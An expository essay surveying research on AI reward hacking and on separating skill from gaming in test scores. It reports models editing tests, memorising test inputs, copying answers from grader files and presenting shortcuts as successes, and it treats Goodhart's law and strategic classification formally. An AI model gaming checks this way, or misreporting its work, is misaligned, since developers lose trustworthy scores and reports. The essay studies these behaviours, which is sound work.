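The idle agent's 38 percent required no skill. GPT-5 may still have been useful, because it may have passed tasks that required a change and failed others by changing something it should have left alone. Checking this would require separate scores for the tasks that need a change and the tasks that don't, since an agent that understands when to refuse could get the same total as one that never starts work.

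### Ability and tendency

A model that can find an exploit may not use it. To study this, researchers have built tests where they know in advance what an exploit would look like.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written task description, so that no honest solution could pass. The "one-off" version changed one expected answer, while the "conflicting" version kept the original check and added an incompatible one. The researchers told the models to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Any model that passed must have violated the description, for example by editing the tests or by writing code that recognised them and gave special answers.

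GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

These rates mix ability with tendency, since

exploit rate = Pr(model tries) × Pr(exploit works, given that it tries).

Suppose two models each try to exploit half the tasks. If one succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts and the other in 40 percent, their exploit rates will be 45 and 20 percent, even though they are equally inclined to cheat. This may be why Zhong and colleagues say that the test measures propensity, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) says that it measures capability.

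Changing the instructions while keeping the model the same comes closer to isolating a model's tendency to cheat. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when strict instructions replaced loose ones, even though the model's ability was unchanged. The wording made no significant difference to scores on the original, solvable tasks. This supports METR's suspicion that prompts affect how often models cheat, although strict wording worked less well for OpenAI's o3, which still exploited 33 percent of the tasks. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving models a formal way to hand a faulty task to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

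Across models, too, a greater ability to find loopholes doesn't always mean a greater tendency to exploit them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) compares how well small models understood their grader's weaknesses with how often they exploited it. The smallest model scored 0.10 for understanding and exploited the grader 8 percent of the time, while several larger ones scored 0.60 to 0.65 and exploited it 45 to 50 percent of the time. Some understanding therefore seems necessary. But Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had the best understanding at 0.82, exploited the grader only 48 percent of the time, less often than the other models tuned to follow instructions. The researchers think safety training may have held it back.

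### When an honest solution exists

Impossible tasks are unusual, and a model might behave better when it can succeed honestly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three data-analysis tasks. In each task, the agent received training data and a public test set, and was asked to score as high as it could on the public set. Each task also contained a planted shortcut that improved the public score but didn't help on a hidden test set.

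In one task, the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent could partly look up a source's result instead of predicting it. This task and one other also contained a real pattern to learn. The last task contained only noise, so the honest response was to report that there was nothing to find.

Across seven agents, language-model judges classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It was above 80 percent on the task with shared sources and about 16 percent on the task with no pattern. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the rest, its rate was 46.8 percent.

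The 57 percent figure covers more than deliberate cheating. The judges could apply the label to ordinary optimisation that happened to produce something useless on the hidden data, which a careless human analyst could easily do too. In half the runs, the instructions forbade using the public test answers directly but didn't warn against shortcuts of this kind, so most of the exploiting there was gaming without cheating. In the other half, the researchers explicitly told agents not to rely on such shortcuts. The rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4.

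In 59 percent of the 681 runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, the agent named the shortcut or questioned the method in its notes. Simple incompetence is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of these runs, though an agent can name a shortcut without recognising it as improper. In 43 percent of the 681 runs, the agent presented the shortcut as a success.

Thaman found much lower rates on tasks such as processing data and searching logs. Models could finish these honestly, but they could also skip steps, interfere with the checks or read answers left in nearby files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took such a shortcut, and the highest rate among 13 models was 13.9 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and general training, had a rate of 0.6 percent. This suggests that the difference comes from later training, though that training differed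 in several ways between the two models, and they probably differ in ability too.

The gap between 57 and 14 percent makes sense because using a shortcut in the data resembles normal modelling, while opening an answer file does not. A model's exploit rate depends on the test. Researchers also chose all these shortcuts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of this research, treats it as settled that models can behave this way and concludes that the main uncertainty is whether they would under natural conditions.

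### Do stronger models exploit more?

Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally exploited impossible tasks more often, although the newer Claude models did so less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *SpecBench*. They asked agents to build 30 large programs, from a data-file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

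Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden results as reward hacking. Some of it plainly was. One agent produced a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But a weak programmer who tries honestly will also write features that fail in combination, and the gap can't distinguish that from an exploit. It is better read as the test-specific part of the visible score, which was smaller for stronger models. (The researchers ranked the models by their MMLU scores, which partly reflect practice with multiple choice.)

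How hard a task is to complete honestly helps reconcile the two findings. When Roth and colleagues made their games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, most models exploited them more. A stronger model finds the same game easier, so it needs a loophole less. In ImpossibleBench no model can pass honestly, so strength only helps a model find an exploit. Zhong and colleagues found more exploiting on altered versions of easy tasks, possibly because a model has to understand the code before it can get around the tests.

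When a model can win either by skill or by an exploit, its skill is a poor predictor of how often it exploits. In Roth and colleagues' full set of games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won similar shares of the games they played without exploits (58.3 and 56.9 percent), but Claude used an exploit in 9.5 percent of its runs and GLM in 25.9 percent. Across all 12 models, the correlation between win rate without exploits and exploit rate is about 0.3, which could easily be chance. The BAITBENCH results are also unclear. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited more than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited slightly less than Gemini 3 Flash, but both differences are within the margin of error.

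### Does calling it a skill excuse it?

Describing an exploit as skilful can sound like approval, and Anthropic's announcement shows how easily the description becomes praise. But whether a model was able to do something, whether it was allowed to, and whether the result was useful are separate questions.

In the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 found a way to change the ticket that the policy's wording allowed, though it went against the policy's purpose. This helped the passenger, who got the flight, but not an airline that wanted the ticket to stay fixed. A model that passes an impossible programming test may have shown just as much ingenuity. But its instructions prohibited this, and its code leaves the developer worse off than a failed test would, because the pass hides the problem.

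Finding a loophole can take the same skill whether or not it is permitted. A company may hire one person to find flaws in its software and prosecute another for using them, though both need to understand the same code.

Giving an exploit a mark of zero, for fear that calling it an ability would excuse it, hides information that people need. An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do if it tried to get round its restrictions needs to count the exploit as evidence. Someone choosing a customer-service agent needs to know that the model may exploit any gap in a policy.

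### Closing the loophole

The best way to check an exploited score is to rerun the test with the loophole closed. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), improved checks found 11 questions that a team of Claude agents had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly.

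The table compares the rerun with the three rules that METR applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports the first and last scores, and the other two can be calculated from its figures.

| Treatment of the 11 questions | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| Count as correct | 86.81% |
| Drop | 86.69% |
| Count as failures | 85.94% |
| Close the loophole and rerun | 86.57% |

The choice of rule hardly changes the total because it affects only 11 questions. But counting all 11 as failures would have been wrong for eight of them, and the agents might have solved some of the other three on a further attempt.

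Thaman closed loopholes across a whole benchmark, which cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent, without lowering the models' task completion rate. In one case, o3 had copied its answer from a file meant only for the grader. With the file gone, it solved the task honestly, so the exploit had only saved it effort.

Reruns are harder to interpret when the rules were unclear. Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87.8 percent instead of 70.1. (A footnote in the same system card gives the original score as 67.9.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 70 to 77.4 percent, so a near tie became a gap of about 10 points. But the corrected version also fixed other mistakes in the tasks, so the loopholes may account for only part of the rise. Anthropic was also correcting a test of its own model, although τ³-bench's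 maintainers later revised all seven of the tasks that Cao identified.

Cao recommends clarifying the policy instead of patching tasks one by one, because an unclear clause will cause trouble again in the next task that relies on it. Software can sometimes block exploits even when the policy has gaps. The written policy for the retail section of τ²-bench had two gaps, but neither affected any task because the ordering system blocked the actions that would have exploited them.

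Closing a loophole can also make the honest task harder. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, exploits almost disappeared, but scores on the original, solvable tasks fell because honest programmers also use tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored those scores, though it left other exploits open. A model that fails a rerun may therefore have lost some legitimate help along with the loophole. An evaluator can allow for this by also rerunning some tasks the model had solved honestly and counting how many it now fails.

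## When a score can be divided into parts

Rerunning a test with its loopholes closed shows how well a person or model can do honestly. People often ask instead how many points of an existing score came from skill and how many came from gaming. That question has a definite answer when skill and gaming contribute points separately, but when some points depend on both, several answers can be equally defensible.

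### Skill plus gaming

The simplest model is a sum,

S = T + G,

where S is a score, T is the contribution of the target skill and G is the contribution of gaming, all measured from the average. Suppose T and G are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with standard deviations of 10 points for skill and 5 for gaming. Someone scores 20 points above average. She could have done so with 20 points of skill and an average amount of gaming, or with 10 points of each, but these combinations are not equally likely. A combination becomes less likely as

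T²/10² + G²/5²

increases, so the likeliest one makes this sum as small as possible while T and G still add up to 20. At that point T/100 equals G/25, which makes T four times G. The likeliest split is therefore 16 points of skill and 4 of gaming, and with normal distributions this is also the average split among everyone with that score. In general,

average T = S × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(G)),

where the variance, Var, is the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of gaming rises to 10, the average split becomes 10 and 10. Nobody's skill has changed, but the same score is now much weaker evidence of it.

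Individuals can be far from these averages. In the original case, about 95 percent of people who score 20 have between 7 and 25 points of skill. Once gaming has spread, the range is −4 to 24, so a few people with that score are less skilled than the average test taker.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the same sum, with random noise in place of gaming. Goodhart's law is the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. The simplest of the paper's four versions of the law applies even when nobody reacts to the measure, because anyone who selects people by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If a college admits everyone who scores more than 20 points above average, its students' mean score will be 24.5 points above average, with 19.6 points from skill and 4.9 from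 gaming.

Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of the law to beat, because one can correct for it with Bayes' rule. Both are right, because the college can correct its estimates by treating a score of 20 as 16 and a score of 25 as 20, but this leaves the applicants in the same order, so it admits the same people.

The correction also depends on the bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum when the error follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common. If the error has a thicker tail than the goal, higher scores among the top scores go with less of what people wanted. A stolen answer key can have a similar effect. Suppose one person in a hundred has a key worth 60 points and nobody else games the test. Someone who scores 25 above average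 almost certainly has 25 points of skill, while someone who scores 60 above average almost certainly has the key and is probably of about average skill.

The scores from one test aren't enough to determine which split is right. If the standard deviations were 5 for skill and 10 for gaming, the scores would have the same distribution as in the original example, but a score of 20 would mean 4 points of skill and 16 of gaming. We can distinguish the two cases with a second test, because its covariance with the first equals the variance of skill, which is 100 in the original example and 25 in this one.

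Skill and gaming may also be correlated. With the original standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, the average split is about 14 for skill and 6 for gaming. With a correlation of −0.5, meaning that more skilled people tend to game less, the average split is 20 for skill and 0 for gaming.

### Why higher stakes spread gaming

The spread of gaming depends on the stakes attached to a score. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people who differ in both their "natural action" (what they would do if nobody were judging them) and their gaming ability. They show that higher stakes make behaviour reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

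A simple version shows why. Suppose a college gives each point of the score a weight of β, and G points of gaming cost a student G²/(2c), where c is the student's gaming ability. The student chooses G to make

βG − G²/(2c)

as large as possible, which gives G = βc. Doubling the weight doubles everyone's gaming, and so doubles its spread. If c has a standard deviation of 10, raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 raises the standard deviation of gaming from 5 to 10, as in the earlier example. The harm comes entirely from the differences between students since, as with coaching, equal gains for everyone would leave the gaps between scores unchanged.

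Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a decision-maker should then give the score. Suppose the college estimates a student's skill as β times the score, with both measured from the average. If skill also has a standard deviation of 10, the average squared error is

100 × ((1 − β)² + β⁴).

| Weight on the score | Standard deviation of gaming | Average squared error |
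|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.59 | 5.9 | 28.9 |
| 0.68 | 6.8 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

A college that takes scores at face value does as badly here as one that ignores them. A college that keeps adjusting the weight it puts on scores to fit the latest data may settle at 0.68, the weight that the resulting data also support. It would do slightly better at 0.59, but that is hard to sustain. Once students have responded to that weight, the data support 0.74, and a rival college that used 0.74 would estimate those students' skill more accurately.

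This advice assumes that whatever students do to raise their scores is pure gaming. Frankel and Kartik point out that the reasoning reverses if the decision-maker wants to know people's gaming ability. In the model, gaming ability is only a readiness to raise one's score when it counts, and a college might value some of what produces that readiness.

Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, found evidence of this in Brazil. The national ENEM exam began as a measure of high schools. Federal universities began adopting it for admissions in 2009, at different times in different states, so similar students took it with low or high stakes. When the stakes rose, the score gap between private and public school students widened by about 10 percent, which suggests that richer students were preparing more. Yet the correlations between scores and later persistence and graduation in college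 also rose, by roughly 10 to 30 percent.

The scores became more predictive even among students on the same college courses, so the result can't simply reflect high scorers getting into better ones. Private school students also improved across a wide range of skills, and tended to improve most in those that best predicted success in college. Some of the extra points that appeared with higher stakes therefore seem to have reflected useful learning, or perhaps diligence. A researcher who classed all of those points as gaming would have put part of the target skill in the wrong column. (The results for earnings were inconclusive because the students were too early in their careers.)

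### When the parts don't add up

Suppose a flaw in a programming test reveals some of the hidden checks used for scoring. A poor programmer can do little with this information, but a good one can use it to find and fix mistakes. The scores, out of 100, might be as follows.

| | Without the exploit | With the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| **Without skill** | 20 | 30 |
| **With skill** | 50 | 90 |

Skill alone adds 30 points and the exploit alone adds 10. Together they add 70, so 30 points appear only when both are present. How much of the score is due to skill depends on how these shared points are counted. They could count as skill, because the exploit adds little without it, or as gaming, because they disappear when the flaw is fixed. They could also be divided in proportion to what skill and the exploit each add alone.

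A well-known compromise is economist Lloyd Shapley's value, which averages each cause's contribution over the orders in which the causes could be added. Skill adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes after the exploit, so its share is 45. The exploit adds 10 or 40, so its share is 25. The shares sum to the full 70 points, and no other rule meets Shapley's full set of fairness conditions. But those conditions were designed for dividing a reward among partners and don't describe anything that happened during the test. Someone with a reason to weight the orders unequally would get different shares without getting any facts wrong.

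The choice of scale can determine whether any points are shared. If skill and the exploit together had produced a score of 75, 15 points would be shared on an additive scale. On a multiplicative scale there would be no interaction, because skill multiplies the score by 2.5 and the exploit by 1.5, whether or not the other is present.

It sometimes makes sense to divide an effect among its causes. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010; first published 1988) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. This can be answered in classical physics because each force has its own law and the forces add. If gravity pulls with 3 newtons and an electrical charge pulls the same way with 5, gravity supplies three-eighths of the total force.

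The geneticist Richard Lewontin took up the harder case, where contributions depend on each other, in a 1974 essay reprinted as Lewontin (2006), *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two men build a wall and both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Similarly, when the programmer uses leaked checks to fix her code, her skill and the leak produce the score together, so we can't divide it between them.

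Lewontin's warning about dividing human differences between genes and environment also applies to groups of test takers. Statisticians can always divide the variation in a group's scores, but the result depends on who is in the group. Suppose the programming test has equal numbers of skilled and unskilled takers, and half of each group uses the exploit. Skill then accounts for 70 percent of the variance in scores, the exploit for 22 percent and their interaction for 8 percent. If 90 percent of each group uses it, the exploit's share falls to 6 percent and skill's rises to 91 percent. The exploit still adds as much to each user's score as before, but it explains little of the difference between people because nearly everyone uses it. If everyone used it, its share would be zero, even though it had raised every score.

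More specific questions about the programmer have definite answers. If the examiner fixes the flaw, her score will fall from 90 to 50, a loss of 40 points. If someone with the same exploit but no skill replaced her, the score would be 30, a loss of 60. The two losses total 100, more than her whole score, because both include the 30 shared points. An examiner deciding whether to fix the flaw needs to know only the 40-point loss, and an employer who can't offer her any leaked checks needs to know only that she scores 50 without them.

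### Improvement and gaming as effects

Some computer scientists distinguish skill from gaming without dividing the score. They study strategic classification, which is how people change their behaviour when they know how a rule will judge them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, compare an action's effect on the judgement with its effect on the outcome the judgement is supposed to predict. Improvement changes both, while gaming changes only the judgement.

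Their running example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and change. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company's rule encourages improvement. If good engineers just happen to contribute more, an applicant who starts contributing will look more skilled without becoming a better engineer. The company would see the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases, so it might not be able to work out from its existing data which kind of behaviour the rule would encourage. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reliably encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what.

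Their formal definition is about averages:

improvement = average outcome after people respond to the rule − average outcome before.

They say the rule encourages improvement if this is above zero, and gaming otherwise. This test is easy to pass. Suppose ten applicants each raise their scores by 20 points, and one of them gains 10 points of skill while the others gain none. Average skill has risen by 1 point, so the rule counts as encouraging improvement, although 19 of every 20 points gained are score inflation.

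One act can also produce some of each. Miller and colleagues describe a rule that rewards only a feature that has no effect on the outcome, as a test score has no effect on the knowledge it measures. People can raise the score directly, or study as well, which raises the skill. In symbols, if s is the amount of extra study and z is the rise in the score, the cost of both is

½(as² + 2bsz + dz²).

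The middle term matters most. If b is negative, studying makes it easier to raise the score. With a = 1, b = −0.5 and d = 1.25, the best choice for someone who gains one unit of reward per point is to raise the score by 1 and study by 0.5, which raises skill by 0.5. The gain in skill then matches only half of the gain in score, though the person made a single decision about how to prepare. If b were 0.5, preparing would get in the way of studying, and the same person would raise the score by 1 while skill fell by 0.5.

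The amount of improvement also depends on which skill the score is meant to measure, as it did with Chicago's arithmetic gains. Suppose a month of contributing to one project raises an applicant's score by 20 points, her skill at maintaining that project by 15 and her general programming skill by 5. Her score gain is then inflated by 5 points for the project's owners and by 15 for an employer who wants general programming skill.

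A real improvement may still not be the kind the evaluator wanted. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who takes statins to lower her risk of heart disease. Her cholesterol and her risk both fall, so she hasn't gamed the risk score, but her doctor might have preferred her to change her diet. Calling this gaming would confuse how she improved with whether she improved. Miller and colleagues note that the word "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

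### Can a scoring rule reward real effort?

An examiner who can't divide a score may still be able to make gaming unattractive. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, show when this is possible. In their model, a student has a fixed amount of effort to spend on several activities. The teacher can't see the effort, only results such as test and homework marks, and chooses a rule for combining them into a grade. Better marks must never lower the grade.

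If students can get better marks by shifting their effort from the intended activities to others, every reasonable grading rule will reward the shift. Otherwise, the teacher can get them to spend their effort as intended by grading on some weighted sum of the marks.

Suppose an hour of study adds 3 marks to both the test and the homework, an hour of preparing to cheat adds 4 marks to the test, and an hour of copying adds 4 to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying. But if the test and homework each count for half, an hour of study adds 3 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 2. Studying raises the grade the most whenever the test counts for between a quarter and three-quarters of it.

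Now suppose that an hour of cheating adds 7 marks to the test and an hour of copying adds 7 to the homework. Two hours of study add only 6 marks to each, so a student gains more by spending those two hours on cheating and copying, however the teacher weights the two scores. The teacher would have to make gaming less productive, for example by supervising the test, or find another kind of work in which studying has the advantage.

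The result assumes that students know how each activity affects their marks and choose accordingly. The teacher also needs to know which activities build skill, and Miller and colleagues point out that this already requires knowledge of causes. Still, the result qualifies Frankel and Kartik's advice. Giving a score less weight reduces gaming, but it also reduces learning if students would have prepared by learning the subject. In their slides, Frankel and Kartik accept that a decision-maker should give the score more weight if what people do to raise it is productive.

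### From 84 to 55 percent on GPQA

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate an AI model's score into parts. They wanted to know whether Claude Sonnet could mark other models' answers without an answer key. They suspected that it could do so only as well as it could answer the questions itself, so they needed a realistic estimate of its ability. They obtained four estimates using GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

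| Estimate | Accuracy | What it assumes, if read as a measure of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Only questions the model finished | 0.840 | It would have done equally well on the others |
| Unfinished questions counted as wrong | 0.626 | It could not have solved any of the others |
| Similar questions from a newer, larger benchmark | 0.547 | The two sets are equally hard and test the same skill |
| Ability inferred from its marking | 0.602 | It marks an answer by solving the question and comparing |

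The largest drop, 21.4 points, comes from unfinished answers, not memorised questions. The model sometimes reached its output limit before giving an answer, and the figures imply that it finished only about three-quarters of the questions. Its score is 0.840 if the unfinished questions are left out and 0.626 if they are counted as wrong. Leaving them out is like METR's option of dropping GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts. Chen and colleagues argue that models run out of room mainly on questions they can't solve, which would make 0.840 much too high. But 0.626 is probably a little low as a measure of knowledge, because random guesses on the unfinished questions would have raised it to about 0.69. For a user who imposes the same limit, 0.626 is the model's actual success rate.

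Chen and colleagues think the next drop, from 0.626 to 0.547, could come from exposure to GPQA's questions. They compared GPQA with the hard physics, chemistry and biology questions in SuperGPQA, which is newer and much larger, so a model is less likely to have seen any particular question. They acknowledge that some of the 7.9 points may reflect differences between the two sets.

That caveat is worth taking seriously. SuperGPQA's questions usually have about ten options, so a guess is less likely to be right. If the researchers kept all the options, and the model guessed whenever it finished a question without knowing the answer, this difference alone would explain about 2.4 of the points. Chance could explain some of the others, since the GPQA figure is based on 198 questions and has a standard error of 3.4 points.

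The two drops may not be separate. If the model finished only 65 percent of the SuperGPQA questions, it got 84 percent of those right, the same as on GPQA. The whole 7.9-point drop would then come from unfinished questions, and someone who compared only finished questions would find no sign of exposure. As with the programmer's score, the size of each part can depend on the order in which one subtracts them.

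The marking estimate uses different evidence. Sonnet marked answers from another model, Claude Haiku, and gave correct answers higher marks than incorrect ones 73.5 percent of the time, counting ties as half. If a judge solves each question itself and approves only answers that match its own, then with four options its accuracy should be

(3 × (2 × 0.735 − 1) + 1) / 4 = 0.60.

This estimate falls between the other two low ones, which somewhat supports the view that 0.840 overstates what the model could do. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because random noise in the marks would make this estimate too low, and mixing easy and hard questions would tend to make it too high. Reading a proposed answer may also help a judge find the right one.

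The two methods give conflicting results for Haiku. Its GPQA accuracy was 0.540 with unfinished questions counted as wrong, but it scored 0.353 on the SuperGPQA questions and 0.691 by the marking method. Subtracting each of these from its GPQA score gives an estimated benefit from exposure of either 18.7 points or minus 15.1. Chen and colleagues sensibly claim agreement only for Sonnet. They suggest that weaker judges gain more from seeing a proposed answer, in which case the two methods measured different abilities.

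### Audits that don't split the score

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of contamination but did not try to estimate how many points it added. They had one copy of a model pass each of 100 multiple-choice questions to another copy, which had to answer without seeing the original. In the control condition, the first copy passed on the question as fully as it could. In the other conditions, between one and nine copies each deleted parts of the question, reworded it and added clutter, and the answering copy received all of their versions.

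With eight garbled versions of each question, 10 of the 12 models beat their own control scores, even though garbling a question shouldn't make it easier. Song and colleagues think that the fragments together helped the models recall the test. But the gain could also have arisen without such recall, because a detail missing from one version may survive in another, and the control condition had only one version. With a single garbled version, only five of the 12 models beat the control. A fairer control would have given the answering copy eight careful versions.

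Even if memory is the cause, the audit can't show what a model would have scored without it. It can only suggest which scores to trust less. Song and colleagues call the rest a real and practically relevant competence, the ability to produce right answers in an exam format.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, do give a number, for MMLU. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and flagged 13.8 percent as contaminated. They then estimated the benefit to models as

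accuracy × share contaminated × 0.4 = 0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 = 0.04,

or about 4 percentage points. They took the 0.4 from an existing method and did not measure it for the models they tested.

They also tested six models on 100 questions in different wordings. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 percent on the originals to 56.4 percent on paraphrases, and to 54.5 percent when the questions described things indirectly instead of naming them. These drops are measured, but contamination may not explain all of them, since an indirect description can make a question harder for anyone. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. The 4-point estimate doesn't use any of these results. Replacing 0.4 with 0.2 would halve it, and the web search results are equally consistent with either value.
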